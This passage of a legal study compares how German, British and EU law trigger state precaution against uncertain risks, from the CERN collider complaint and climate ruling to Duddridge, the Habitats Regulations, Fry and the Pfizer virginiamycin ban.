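The Constitutional Court agreed with her on one procedural point, that she did not have to wait for a final judgment in the main proceedings. The court reasoned that CERN would reach the disputed energy before then, and if she was right about the consequences, she would lose her rights for good.

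### What the state owes when the harm is apocalyptic

The court first limited the duty. Article 2(2) does not entitle anyone to have every conceivable risk excluded, and it does not oblige the state to disprove every warning of a conceivable disaster. Judges do not have to help unproven theories prevail. However, officials bear a heightened responsibility when they base decisions on uncertain forecasts, especially in unexplored areas of science. They must gather the broadest possible information and assess the risk as rationally as they can.

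The court then applied the sliding scale from police law to the duty to protect. If many people could suffer severe harm, a tendency towards that harm that officials can recognise in advance is enough in principle to trigger the duty. If a scientific project could have apocalyptic consequences, it must be practically certain, given the state of science and technology, that they will not occur. A danger derived only from theory may even count, exceptionally, as an interference with the right to life.

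What the state has to do depends on the kind of uncertainty.

| State of knowledge | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| Accepted science leaves reasonable doubt about whether harm will occur | Make every effort to recognise possible dangers early, so that it can counter them |
| Catastrophic or apocalyptic harm is a comprehensible possibility that scientists discuss, or that experts cannot fully exclude | Take suitable precautions, or desist if the state itself takes part in creating the risk |
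| Someone points to a hypothetical chain of causes beyond any reasonable doubt of this kind | Nothing, because this is residual risk |

The duty in the middle row is one of the strongest precautionary duties in German law, and the court did not make it depend on the cost of the precautions or the benefits of the project. A state that funds the experiment and votes on how to run it must withdraw from the dangerous conduct, whereas a state that only regulates a private laboratory can choose among suitable safeguards.

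The constitution nevertheless also protects research, in Article 5(3). The court held that the state may support research despite some unavoidable residual risk, since large experiments at the edge of knowledge can always produce surprises. The state must first exhaust the available sources of knowledge and carry out a risk analysis with expert assessment. The court warned against making these requirements so strict that they stifle research. They are meant to keep scientific discussion open and ensure that officials follow its results.

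### What a complainant has to show

The complaint failed before the court considered whether Germany had breached its duty. A complainant must first show coherently that a danger exists, and then that the state has either done nothing or taken obviously useless measures. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court, in English, as saying that the complainant had failed to give "a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen.

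The court set minimum standards for a warning. Citing isolated voices or a general distrust of the laws of physics is not enough. Someone who has reasonable doubts must at least address others' attempts to refute the claim. In highly developed natural sciences, the argument must also meet a sufficient professional standard and not rest on auxiliary assumptions that contradict the field's established knowledge. The complainant had relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity". By her own account, nobody had published the relevant additions to the theory or worked them out even in outline.

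A warning must also be open to independent checking. The complainant had predicted a disaster and then cited that same disaster to explain why the experiments were dangerous. If courts accepted this, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a catastrophe to fit it. She also could not meet her obligation by asking the state to prove her wrong. The court reasoned that without some minimum standard, officials could not tell the warnings they must investigate from mere prophecy.

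She argued that the stakes were high enough to make up for any gaps in her account. The court disagreed, holding that the size of the harm obliges the state to intervene only once there is a substantiated warning. Even when the feared harm is the destruction of the Earth, a complainant must show at least a conceivable connection between the experiment and the disaster. On the sliding scale, a very large H lowers the probability required, but the complainant must still provide evidence for that probability.

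#### Why the government's assessment stood

The complainant also accused the government of adopting the majority view without examining it. The court found this part of her complaint inadmissible too, but explained why it would have failed anyway. The state must consider every tenable scientific finding, but does not have to follow each one. As in Wyhl, it is up to the executive to weigh the conflicting opinions.

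The judges found that most scientists ruled out the premises on which the disaster scenarios depended and regarded the scenarios as refuted. Even the minority claimed only that nobody had yet disproved their models, which relied on many uncertain assumptions. In the court's view, a purely theoretical possibility of this kind does not become an objective doubt just because the majority cannot falsify it. Otherwise, the court thought, physicists could conduct no experiments in particle physics at all, because controversy in the field is constant.

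The government could therefore rely on tried and tested knowledge. The court acknowledged that this knowledge could still be wrong, and described scientific knowledge, in a phrase from its Kalkar decision, as merely the latest state of possible error that nobody has yet refuted.

#### The difference from the nuclear cases

The complainant could cite two earlier rulings on nuclear power, Kalkar and a 1979 decision on the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor, in which the court had taken residents' fears seriously. The court replied that nobody in those cases had disputed the hazard. A reactor contains lethal radioactive material, and the question was whether engineers could keep it under control. In the CERN case, the parties disagreed about whether a hazard existed.

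A resident near a reactor can start from an agreed danger and look for a gap in the defences, such as a wall that an airliner could break through. Someone who warns of a new kind of hazard must first show that the hazard exists, and the court demands the most from her at that stage.

### Whether the two demands fit together

Under the decision, the state must act on an apocalyptic possibility that experts cannot fully exclude. The complainant insisted that nobody had empirically refuted her warning, but she lost because the court treats that as a different claim.

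Suppose chemists know that a mixture can explode above 200 degrees but disagree about whether a new reactor will get that hot. Experts applying accepted knowledge cannot rule out an explosion, so the state has to take precautions if the possible harm is catastrophic. If someone else warns that an unknown form of energy might ignite the mixture at room temperature, she has given the chemists nothing to examine, even if no experiment has ever refuted her.

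The distinction works well in particle physics, which has a mature theory and a long experimental record. It is harder to apply in a young field, where experts agree on too few premises to rule out much and lack established knowledge against which to test a warning. The court did not decide how strict a judge should be in such a field. Its wording favours some leniency, since it tied the demand for professional argument particularly to the theoretically advanced sciences and called for greater care in unexplored territory. On that reading, a warning about a poorly understood technology would still have to describe a mechanism and answer objections, but it would not have to fit a settled theory.

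The substantiation requirement is also a heavy burden for private citizens, who rarely have a developer's data or a physicist's training. The state must investigate and recognise danger early whether or not anyone sues. A government could therefore breach these duties for years without facing an admissible complaint.

The decision also has limited weight as a precedent. A chamber of three judges refused to accept the complaint for decision, and the outcome did not depend on the generous passages about precaution because the complainant had failed to establish any danger. No one has yet won a case by relying on those passages. A later court could follow them, since they develop principles from Kalkar, but it could also read them more narrowly.

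### The case against a right to zero risk

The complainant in effect claimed a right to have the state exclude the risk completely. One objection, familiar from Kalkar, is that nobody could satisfy such a right, because scientific knowledge is never certain. The right would also conflict with other people's rights, including the freedom of research, and would let anyone veto an activity by imagining a bad enough outcome.

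It would also leave open what makes a risk acceptable. Wallenfels, in *Gefahr und allgemeines Lebensrisiko*, argues that the traditional method of weighing probability against harm cannot by itself explain which risks the state averts and which it tolerates. The Constitutional Court's own criterion, from Kalkar, is the social one that everyone has to bear the remaining uncertainty.

The reply is that extinction differs from other harms. Engineers can learn from a bridge collapse, but nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that destroyed the Earth. The risk would also fall on billions of people who had no say in the experiment and no share in its benefits. The complainant only wanted CERN to stay at energies already in use until the question was settled, which would have delayed the research but not ended it.

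Experts can be wrong even when their calculations show no risk. Suppose that three independent safety arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal error. The chance that all three fail is one in a million. With eight billion lives at stake, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. These figures are invented, and most physicists would put the chance of error far lower, but the example shows why a majority view that there is no danger may not be enough when the possible harm is this large.

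The same arithmetic shows where the reply goes wrong. Anyone can attach a probability of one in a million to any story, and if H is large enough, the product will look alarming. The probability is informative only if it is based on something other than the size of the disaster. The reply therefore gives a good reason to insist on independent safety reviews that test their own assumptions, but it does not establish a right to zero risk. The court demanded less than such reviews. It required the government to consider all tenable findings, but did not ask whether the reviewers were sufficiently independent of the organisation whose machine they were reviewing.

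### The climate decision and future freedom

In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court found another way to make the state act early, after several groups of complainants challenged the Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019 as too weak. In the headnotes to its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the court confirmed that the state's duty to protect covers the risks of climate change. It added that this duty can include an objective duty towards future generations, which binds the state even though people who do not yet exist cannot sue.

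The court still found no violation of the duty to protect, according to a policy brief by the Ecologic Institut. Parliament had set targets and passed measures, which was enough under the narrow standard of review.

They succeeded with an argument about freedom. Global warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people emit, so whatever one generation uses is no longer available to the next. If a country may emit 100 more units and its law allows 90 of them by 2030, parliament would have to make drastic cuts within a short time after that. Since almost everything people do still causes emissions, those cuts would restrict how they travel, heat their homes and earn a living. A law that permits generous emissions today therefore commits the state to severe restrictions on freedom later.

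The court called this an "advance effect similar to an encroachment". According to Max Planck Law's *Climate Protection, the German Federal Constitutional Court* (2023), this was the real innovation of the decision. It allowed the complainants to treat the Act as the state's own interference with their future freedom, which has to be proportionate, rather than as a failure to protect them, which must be glaring before the court objects. The court declared the Act incompatible with fundamental rights to the extent that it lacked sufficient rules for cutting emissions from 2031 (Federal Constitutional Court, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*, 2021).

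This reasoning does not extend to every future harm. Max Planck Law emphasises that irreversibility linked present and future in the climate case, because no later law can restore Greenland's melted glaciers. Pension systems may also burden later generations, but a parliament can reform them. The article contrasts the climate case with a 2016 complaint about conditions in nursing homes, which the court rejected partly because the complainants could not show with the required probability that they would ever need such care. In the climate case, the passage of time was enough to endanger the complainants' rights.

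The court also had an unusually firm standard to apply, because parliament had already adopted a climate target and the judges mainly required it to extend its own plan beyond 2030. In the collider case there was no comparable plan, and the causal chain was in dispute. The climate decision is therefore most useful against harm that is well established, cumulative and hard to reverse. For a sudden catastrophe that may never happen, a complainant still has to rely mainly on the duty to protect.

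### Ramstein and danger from abroad

The collider decision left open whether Germany must protect people from an international organisation to which it belongs. Fifteen years later the court decided a related question about an allied state. In 2010 and 2011 the US air force told the German defence ministry that it was building a satellite relay station at its Ramstein base and would also use the station to control armed drones abroad. Germany raised no objection. In August 2012 a US drone strike in Yemen killed relatives of the complainants, who later went to court to make Germany stop the use of the base for such missions.

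In 2019 the higher administrative court in Münster ordered the government to satisfy itself that these missions complied with international law. The Federal Administrative Court reversed that judgment the following year, and the case went to the Constitutional Court.

In its judgment of 15 July 2025, the court distinguished a general mandate to protect from a concrete duty. The mandate requires Germany to uphold basic human rights and the core rules of international humanitarian law in matters that reach abroad, but an individual cannot sue on it. It becomes a concrete duty, on which an individual can rely, if two conditions hold:

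- German public authority has a sufficient connection with the conduct, which requires a specific contribution of some weight.
- There is a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate rules that protect life. Weighty evidence must make such violations a matter of serious fear and not just a possibility.

The victims need not be German or live in Germany. The complainants met the first condition because the relay station was central to the missions and stood on German soil. They failed the second because the court gave considerable weight to the government's legal view, provided it was tenable, and found the American reading of international law tenable too. ECCHR (2025), the human rights organisation that supported the complainants, objected in *No responsibility, no consequences* that the court had failed to send a strong signal even though nobody disputed the base's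 role.

Frau and Brunner doubt that the phrase "a specific contribution of some weight" settles much. They also trace the general mandate to earlier cases in which people could hardly protect themselves. In one of these, a 2021 decision on IT security, the court held that the mandate becomes a concrete duty to protect users from third parties when the state learns of a security gap. They suggest the idea could extend to social media, where users face a company far more powerful than they are.

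The collider decision and Ramstein set different thresholds for the state's duty to act. The duty can arise when experts are unable to exclude an apocalyptic harm, but a mere possibility that another state is violating international law is not enough. The court has not said which threshold applies if a foreign project threatens catastrophe for people in Germany. The sliding scale seems the better guide there, because the Ramstein test was designed for another state's violations of international law, and a dangerous experiment may not violate any.

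A complainant who passes either threshold may still not get the measure she wants. On 3 February 2026 a chamber applied the Ramstein principles and refused to accept a complaint by a Palestinian living in Gaza about German arms exports to Israel. According to ECCHR's (2026) summary of the decision, the constitution obliges the state to protect people but does not usually entitle an individual to demand a specific measure.

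## How British law makes ministers consider precaution

Like many of the German complainants, three families in north-east London sought a court order in the early 1990s requiring the state to guard against a harm that scientists could neither confirm nor rule out. Britain had no constitutional duty to protect, and the Human Rights Act was still years away, so the families had to base their case on a statute on electricity supply, a White Paper and an article of the European treaty.

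### The cables under South Woodford

National Grid was laying six underground cables of 275,000 volts each between Tottenham and Redbridge. The Independent reported in 1994 that the parents of three children living near the route in South Woodford feared a sixfold increase in the risk of childhood leukaemia and other cancers from the electromagnetic field. In *ex parte Duddridge*, brought in the children's names, the parents sought judicial review of a decision by the responsible minister, Michael Heseltine, not to limit such fields.

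The Electricity Act 1989 required the minister to use his powers in the way best calculated to protect the public from dangers arising from the supply of electricity, and allowed him to make regulations for that purpose. The families needed a rule about how much evidence of danger would oblige him to regulate the cables. They relied on the government's 1990 White Paper, *This Common Inheritance*, and on Article 130r of the European treaty, the forerunner of today's Article 191. They argued that both obliged the minister to act on the mere possibility of serious harm.

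The Divisional Court dismissed the claim on 3 October 1994. Tan (1994), in *No duty to issue electric cable guidelines*, reports that the minister's own experts accepted a possible connection between the fields and childhood leukaemia but wanted more research. Mrs Justice Smith held that his decision could therefore be challenged only if he was legally obliged to apply the precautionary principle, and she found no such obligation. The White Paper called for action where there was a significant risk, and the minister had reasonably concluded that the risk in this case was not significant. Article 130r set out principles on which the Community would base its future environmental policy. By accepting it, a member state had agreed that the Community would make such a policy, but had not promised to act in any particular way before the policy existed.

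A year later the Court of Appeal refused the families leave to appeal. According to The Independent's *Cable cancer risk did not call for new rules* (1995), Sir Iain Glidewell accepted that the minister would have to make regulations if the cables created a risk of injury, but held that the evidence did not establish one. One of the families' experts had described a "weak possibility" that long exposure might increase the risk of leukaemia, especially in young children. The other did not believe anyone had yet established a causal link, but said nobody could dismiss an increased risk.

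The court treated risk as a fact that the evidence had to establish first, so the possibility of a risk did not trigger the duty. This is narrower than everyday speech, in which even a weak possibility of leukaemia is a risk.

The experts' evidence closely resembles what the German judges in the Wyhl case called a potential for concern. German parents might still have lost, since the man who lived beside a phone mast lost on similar evidence in 2002. The Wyhl judges took their broad idea of precaution from the wording of the Atomic Energy Act, whereas the British Electricity Act referred only to dangers.

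*Duddridge* left ministers free to be cautious. Heseltine could have limited the fields under the same Act, and a cable company would have struggled to show that he had acted irrationally. In 2024 the High Court upheld a minister's urgent order on puberty blockers, made under the Medicines Act 1968. Lexis+, a legal information service, notes that the court applied the precautionary principle. Claimants trying to force ministers to take precautions have been less successful. The Good Law Project, a campaign group, tried to establish a precautionary principle in the law of England and Wales by challenging the government's Clean Air Strategy, but the High Court found its grounds unarguable and refused permission to bring the case.

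### What the risk assessment group told officials

The courts would not say when ministers had to be cautious, so the government needed its own guidance, particularly after the BSE crisis. A group of officials, the Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment (ILGRA), provided it in *The Precautionary Principle: Policy and Application* (2002), which ministers agreed to publish. The paper is not law, but it sets out a trigger for precaution more precisely than the White Paper did.

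Officials should invoke the principle when two conditions hold:

- They have good reason to believe that harm might occur to the environment or to human, animal or plant health, even if the likelihood is remote.
- The uncertainty is so great that the best available scientific advice cannot assess the risk with enough confidence to inform a decision.

The good reason can be evidence of actual harm, an analogy with something known to be dangerous, or a sound theory of how the harm would come about, with peer review where necessary. A warning about a wholly new hazard can therefore qualify, provided that someone explains how it would cause harm.

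The second condition makes precaution narrower than caution in general. A chemical works that stores a well-known toxic gas may deserve very strict rules, but the precautionary principle does not apply because engineers understand the risk. ILGRA gave BSE and genetic modification as cases where even the most advanced science could not determine how great the risk was.

ILGRA wanted officials to continue assessing risk after they had invoked the principle. They should fill the gaps with assumptions, build a range of "credible scenarios" that included the most likely and the worst case where possible, and then assess each scenario in the usual way. Suppose a new flame retardant accumulates in the body and resembles a compound that damages the thyroid. Officials might assume in one scenario that it is harmless at current levels, and in another that it slows the development of several thousand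 children. They could then compare what a warning label, a concentration limit or a ban would achieve in each.

When nobody can estimate the likelihood of a harm at all, officials using ILGRA's method assume that it will happen, setting its probability to one, and work out what a sensible response would cost. The requirement of a good reason rules out groundless claims, and officials must also keep their assumptions and measures proportionate. Under the German sliding scale, by contrast, the required probability falls as the possible harm grows.

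On the burden of proof, the guidance was that whoever created the hazard should normally provide at least the information needed for a decision, though departments could decide how much more to require. Britain's licensing systems already differed on this. Nuclear operators assessed their own risks and had to answer the regulator's questions about why they could not reduce them further, whereas the pesticide regulator assessed the risks itself using the applicant's data. Departments were to impose a ban only as a last resort and had to keep each decision under review. If they expected research to reduce the uncertainty by a known date, they were to consider committing in advance to a review at that point.

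This is a fairly complete design for a legal trigger, but a citizen cannot enforce it as one. Enforcement inside government comes from the Regulatory Policy Committee, which examines the evidence behind proposed regulations. Under its 2020 *RPC guidance note on ‘using the precautionary principle’*, the committee uses ILGRA's criteria to test departments that rely on precaution. It does not accept weak evidence alone, because a department could then use the principle to defend any measure whose need it had failed to demonstrate. The department must show that it is unlikely to be able to assess the risk before it is too late to intervene effectively. The committee only comments on this part of a proposal, and the department decides whether to invoke precaution.

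### The Environment Act and its policy statement

Parliament put precaution into a general statute when Britain left the EU. Section 17(5) of the *Environment Act 2021* lists five environmental principles, including "the precautionary principle, so far as relating to the environment". The minister responsible for the environment must publish a statement explaining how ministers should interpret and proportionately apply these principles.

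The Act defines the natural environment as living organisms other than people, their habitats, and land, air and water. Its precautionary principle therefore covers a chemical that escapes into a river, including any harm the polluted river might do to people, but not a household appliance that might injure its owner without affecting nature. This makes it narrower than the principle in ILGRA's guidance, which extended to human health generally. According to the policy statement, however, other laws may require precaution in fields such as health and food safety.

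Section 19 of the *Environment Act 2021*, in force since 1 November 2023, requires ministers to have "due regard" to the policy statement when they make policy. They need not take any step that would have no significant environmental benefit or would be disproportionate to the benefit. The duty does not apply to policy on defence, national security, tax, public spending or how the government divides its resources. It also does not apply to policy relating to Wales, which has devolved powers over the environment.

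The duty to consider the statement also applies only when ministers make policy. The UK government's *Environmental principles policy statement* (2023) gives a funding scheme as an example. A minister who designs the scheme must consider the principles, but an official who later awards money to a particular organisation need not. The duty does not cover individual licences or planning permissions, even though those decisions let particular activities go ahead. Section 19 does not require ministers to make policy, so it would not have helped the families in *Duddridge* to obtain regulations.

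#### Uncertainty and innovation in the statement

The statement describes the principles as guidance that "cannot dictate policy decisions by ministers". Precaution applies when there is plausible evidence that a policy could cause serious or irreversible environmental damage, but scientists are uncertain how likely or severe the damage would be. The greater the risk of serious damage, the less certainty ministers need before they act. The German scale compares the severity of harm with its probability, while the British one compares the overall risk with the strength of the evidence. Under both, someone must first show that the danger is more than speculative.

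Policymakers do not have to prove that a policy is free of risk. Suppose the government wants farmers to spread crushed rock on their fields to absorb carbon dioxide, and a few soil scientists warn that traces of nickel could build up permanently. If the warning is plausible, officials should tell the minister about it and consider a smaller trial or a delay. The minister may still proceed after weighing the damage against the climate benefit.

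Under the statement, new technologies should not have to meet a higher safety standard than existing ones with a comparable level of risk, and precaution should hold back an innovation only where the risk outweighs the benefits, including potential benefits. A sensible argument for this is that an old technology may be more dangerous than its replacement, and banning the replacement would keep the old one in use. The rule is harder to apply when precaution is most relevant, because if nobody can estimate a new technology's risk, nobody can compare it with the old one's. Counting potential benefits can also make the comparison favour the new technology if an enthusiastic developer estimates them and nobody estimates the potential harms.

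The Office for Environmental Protection (OEP), the watchdog the Act created, raised a similar objection before the government adopted the statement. It advised that the draft was too narrow because the wording implied that precaution mattered only when environmental effects were likely and substantial. It also thought adding the promotion of innovation confused a principle about uncertainty with a separate policy goal. The government did not follow this advice.

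### What due regard demands in court

The phrase "due regard" was already familiar from the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to consider equality in everything they do. The Office for Environmental Protection's *A review of implementation of the duty to have due regard* (2025) reports that judges applying that Act expect decision-makers to consider the relevant matters with substance, rigour and an open mind. They must do this before deciding, and cannot assemble a justification afterwards. The duty does not dictate the decision, so a minister who takes an alarming assessment seriously complies even if they then approve the policy.

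The first case on section 19 began weeks after the duty took effect. In December 2023 a minister approved a written statement discouraging local councils from setting higher energy efficiency standards for new homes than the national ones. According to *Court of Appeal Rules of Section 19 of the Environment Act 2021* (2025), a note by the barristers' chambers Francis Taylor Building, nobody had told the minister about the new duty. Officials assessed the policy against the environmental principles only later. The campaign group Rights: Community: Action asked the High Court to quash the statement, but the judge accepted the late assessment because officials had carried it out rigorously and with an open mind.

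That reasoning alarmed people who had expected section 19 to replace the protection that EU law gave the principles. The legal scholar Colin Murray argues in *Rights Community Action and the limits of 'Due Regard'* that the judgment cast doubt on that expectation. If a department could consider the environment after announcing its policy, the duty would do little more than produce paperwork.

On 25 July 2025 the Court of Appeal took a stricter view of timing. The Office for Environmental Protection's *OEP notes Court of Appeal decision on application of the EPPS* explains that a later assessment cannot cure an earlier failure to comply. Cornerstone Barristers' *Court of Appeal Gives Judgment on Local Energy Efficiency Standards* reports that the court still dismissed the appeal. The campaigners had therefore established a point of law without overturning the policy. They then took the case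 to the Supreme Court, whose case summary, *R (on the application of Rights: Community: Action Limited)*, includes among the issues whether the minister had due regard.

As in other judicial reviews, a claimant who wins on due regard usually gets only a fresh decision. This is still useful, because a department that must write down a plausible irreversible harm before it decides may change its plans. If it does not, opponents can quote the document.

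### What the watchdog found

Whether that happens depends on how seriously departments take the exercise. For its 2025 review, the OEP commissioned consultants, interviewed 26 officials in eight departments and obtained information about 18 policy decisions. Departments had prepared well, with training, templates and guidance. But the Treasury's Green Book, the main manual for appraising policies, still did not mention the duty, although the government had promised to add it.

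In 16 of the 18 decisions, officials did not record how the policy would affect the government's environmental targets or its plan for meeting them. The other two decisions, on farm payments and recycling, both came from the environment department. The OEP found no such analysis in any other department, which is a poor result for a duty meant to make the whole government consider the environment.

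The review covered roughly the first year and a selection of departments. It provides better evidence about procedure than about outcomes, because departments readily shared their training materials but were slower and less willing to explain how they had applied the duty to actual policies. No one outside government can therefore say how often section 19 has led a minister to postpone or abandon a policy because of scientific uncertainty. The OEP recommended that departments publish their assessments.

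### The Habitats Regulations

British law contains one precautionary rule that does decide cases. The Conservation of Habitats and Species Regulations 2017, which implement a 1992 EU directive, protect a network of important wildlife sites. They bind any public body deciding whether to approve a plan or project, such as a housing estate or a port, and work in two steps.

The authority first asks whether the project is likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, alone or in combination with other projects. If so, it must make an "appropriate assessment" of how the project would affect the site. Under regulation 63(5), it may agree to the project only once it has ascertained that the project will not harm the site's integrity.

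In the *Waddenzee* case of 2004, which concerned mechanical cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, the European Court of Justice held that the authority must be certain, beyond reasonable scientific doubt, that there will be no harmful effects. In later judgments the court added that an assessment may not contain gaps and must reach complete, precise and definitive conclusions.

Under the Habitats Regulations, a developer therefore loses if scientists cannot show that a project is harmless. Uncertainty had the opposite effect in *Duddridge*, where the families lost because scientists could not show that the cables were harmful. If the experts' evidence about leukaemia had been about harm to a protected colony of birds from a project that needed approval, the authority would probably have had to refuse approval.

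This is a proof-of-safety rule, and it has operated for decades without halting development across the country because the regulations limit it. It applies only to designated sites and to one kind of harm. The doubt must be scientific and reasonable, so a purely hypothetical harm is not enough to stop a bypass. Regulation 64 also allows a harmful project to proceed for imperative reasons of overriding public interest if there is no alternative, with compensation elsewhere for the damage. The regulations therefore allow cost to be weighed only at the end and under strict conditions, whereas section 19 lets a minister weigh it from the start.

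#### Nutrient pollution and new homes

The rule became politically contentious when it began to affect ordinary housing. New homes produce waste water containing nitrogen and phosphorus, which feed algae and other organisms that use up the oxygen in rivers and wetlands. A few hundred houses add little of either to a large catchment, but under the regulations an authority must consider their effect in combination with everything else.

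In 2018 the European court gave a strict ruling on nitrogen from Dutch farms. Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, responded by advising English planning authorities on protected sites at risk from excess nutrients. They should not permit development affecting such a site unless they could conclude that it would do no harm. A note of August 2020 applied this advice to the Somerset Levels. A developer could usually satisfy the authority through "nutrient neutrality", which means offsetting the extra pollution so that the site receives no more than before, for instance by creating a wetland that filters the water. Builders complained that the advice would block development around the Somerset Levels, because there was very little room for such offsets there.

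### Fry and the difference between law and policy

One of the affected builders, C G Fry & Son, took its case to the highest court. In December 2015 it had obtained outline planning permission for 650 homes near Wellington in Somerset. Outline permission approves a project in principle and leaves specified details for later. In June 2020 the council approved the details of a phase of 190 homes, subject to further conditions, such as on drainage and tree protection. Natural England issued its advice two months later.

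When the company asked the council to confirm that it had met several of the remaining conditions, the council refused to do so without an appropriate assessment. It calculated that the phase would add about 41 kilograms of phosphorus a year, with nothing to offset it, and could not conclude that the wetland downstream would be safe. A planning inspector, the High Court and the Court of Appeal agreed with the council.

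On 22 October 2025, the UK Supreme Court held in *C G Fry & Son Limited v Secretary of State* that the duty under the regulations to assess a project applies to any approval that allows the project to go ahead, including a late decision about conditions. Lord Sales reasoned that the precautionary purpose would fail if an authority that had overlooked a danger, or had not known the relevant science, could never consider the danger later.

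The company still won, because the regulations did not cover this wetland. It was a Ramsar site, named after an international convention on wetlands, and only the government's planning policy said that councils should give such sites the same protection. The court held that the council had treated policy as legislation. Planning permission gives a developer a legal right to build on its terms, and government policy cannot weaken that right. None of the permission's conditions concerned phosphorus in the wetland, so the council could not use them to impose a new requirement. It could have revoked or modified the permission, but would have had to pay compensation.

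The same houses and scientific advice would have led to a different result beside a site that the regulations protected. A precautionary policy can influence the decision to grant a permission, but an authority cannot use it to reopen one already granted when the science changes. For that, the authority needs a power in legislation or a suitable condition in the original permission. Lord Sales reasoned, with some force, that developers would hesitate to spend money if each new scientific finding or ministerial statement could stop them halfway. But this means a development may go ahead after scientists have identified a harm that nobody recognised at the outset.

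### What leaving the EU removed

Parliament kept the Habitats Regulations in force after Brexit, along with other EU-derived rules that lawyers now call assimilated law. In *Fry*, the Supreme Court found that Brexit had not changed the regulations' protective purpose, and it interpreted them using ordinary British methods of reading legislation. Landmark Chambers (2024) had made a similar point about the Court of Appeal's judgment in the case, saying that later laws removing EU principles were unlikely to change the outcome because the judges had not relied on the direct effect of those principles.

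The general principles of EU law stopped being part of domestic law at the start of 2024, so a claimant can no longer challenge a decision by relying on precaution as a free-standing EU principle. *Duddridge* suggests that individuals lost less than it might seem, since the treaty article had never by itself obliged a minister to act. But the article did guide the EU institutions, which turned precaution into detailed directives that Britain had to implement. Section 19 guides British ministers more loosely and does not require anyone to produce such rules.

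Brexit also removed an outside check. The European Commission could take Britain to the European court for failing to apply a directive, and the court could impose fines. The OEP can investigate public authorities and take them to British courts, but it cannot fine them. Most importantly, EU law took priority over Acts of Parliament while Britain was a member, so Parliament could not lawfully weaken the test in *Waddenzee* without the agreement of the other member states. Parliament can now do so by an ordinary majority.

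Ministers soon tried to use that freedom. In 2023 the government proposed exempting new housing from the nutrient rules, but the House of Lords voted the change down. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025, which became law two months after *Fry*, changes the rules less directly. Natural England can draw up a plan for a particular kind of environmental damage in an area, and a developer who pays a levy towards it no longer needs a separate assessment of that damage. Ministers may approve such a plan only if they conclude that its conservation measures will outweigh the harm. The test for the damage a plan covers is therefore whether nature is likely to be better off overall, rather than whether reasonable doubt remains about a particular project.

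## How much evidence is needed and who must supply it

The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be, and the burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence falls short. People often conflate these rules, which together explain why the families in *Duddridge* lost when the science was unsettled, but developers lose in that situation under the Habitats Regulations. Halkenhäuser's *Vorsorge als Prinzip* (2025), a German study of precaution in EU law, treats them as separate questions.

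Suppose doctors wonder whether a food preservative damages the kidneys. One country lets its agency ban the preservative on reasonable suspicion, while another forbids its sale until the maker shows it is safe.

| What scientists know | Agency must show reasonable suspicion | Maker must show safety |
|---|---|---|
| Several studies point to kidney damage | Off the market | Off the market |
| Nobody has studied the question | On the market | Off the market |
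| Good studies find no damage | On the market | On the market |

If the first country lowered its standard of proof, the agency could act on weaker evidence. Without a change in the burden of proof, it still could not act against a preservative that nobody had studied, because it would have no evidence at all.

### The "purely hypothetical" test

EU rules on pesticides, animal feed, medicines and many other products bind German authorities. When they take precautions in these fields, they must meet the European courts' standard of proof. They need not prove that a risk is real or how serious it is. But under the leading judgment, quoted in Segnana (2002), *The Precautionary Principle*, they may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the suspicion.

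The EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, explained this standard on 11 September 2002 in *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo*. It divided risk assessment into two tasks. Scientists estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The political institutions then decide how much risk is too much, and may consider whether the harm would be lasting, delayed or irreversible. They are not allowed to aim for zero risk. If the data are too thin for a full assessment, the institutions can still act, as long as the assessment is as thorough as the circumstances allow.

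#### Virginiamycin and the split scientific advice

For decades farmers had mixed small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin into animal feed because it made the animals grow faster on less food. Virginiamycin belongs to the streptogramins, a family of drugs that doctors use against some dangerous infections. Scientists feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people. On 17 December 1998 the Council, made up of the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives. It left four others on the market, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The industry was likely to lose €180 million a year, according to a press abstract on European Sources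 Online. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

Official scientific advice supported the company. Denmark had already imposed a national ban in January 1998, and the European Commission had asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition whether the Danish evidence justified it. The committee thought it did not. It saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where doctors did not yet use streptogramins. It shared the general concern about resistance, but wanted figures on how much of it passed from livestock to people before a full assessment. It thought the research could safely come first, because no harm would occur in the meantime and monitoring would reveal any significant rise in resistance.

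The Council relied on other parts of the committee's own analysis, on reports from international and national health bodies, and on several pieces of research that the *Pfizer* judgment describes:

- In Danish shops, researchers had found resistant *Enterococcus faecium*, a common gut bacterium, in 22 per cent of pork products and 54 per cent of poultry products.
- A Dutch farmer and one of his turkeys carried resistant bacteria with the same genetic fingerprint.
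- A resistance gene had moved from one strain of the bacterium to another in a test tube and, in a study that Denmark submitted after the committee's opinion, in the guts of live rats.

Pfizer found weaknesses in all of the evidence. The farmer might have infected the turkey, or both might have picked up the bacteria elsewhere. The laboratory strains were nearly identical, which makes gene transfer between them easier, and the rats lacked the gut flora of animals living in natural conditions. In more than thirty years of use, nobody had recorded a patient infected with streptogramin-resistant *E. faecium* of animal origin.

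The Council did not claim the studies were conclusive. Experts on both sides agreed that researchers could almost never trace a resistant bacterium to its source, because *E. faecium* is everywhere, including on vegetables and fish. When the judges asked at the hearing what evidence would justify a ban, Pfizer answered that it would take the first infection, or the first proof that resistant bacteria had colonised a human or transferred their resistance to one.

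The court upheld the ban. As Segnana recounts, it reasoned that precaution would lose its purpose if the institutions had to wait for the harm it was meant to prevent. Resistance is also virtually irreversible, so the institutions could protect a family of drugs that doctors still used little. The evidence had not shown that resistance from animal feed had ever harmed a patient, but it supported each step by which that could happen. The complainant in the collider case had no comparable evidence for any of the steps leading to the harm she alleged.

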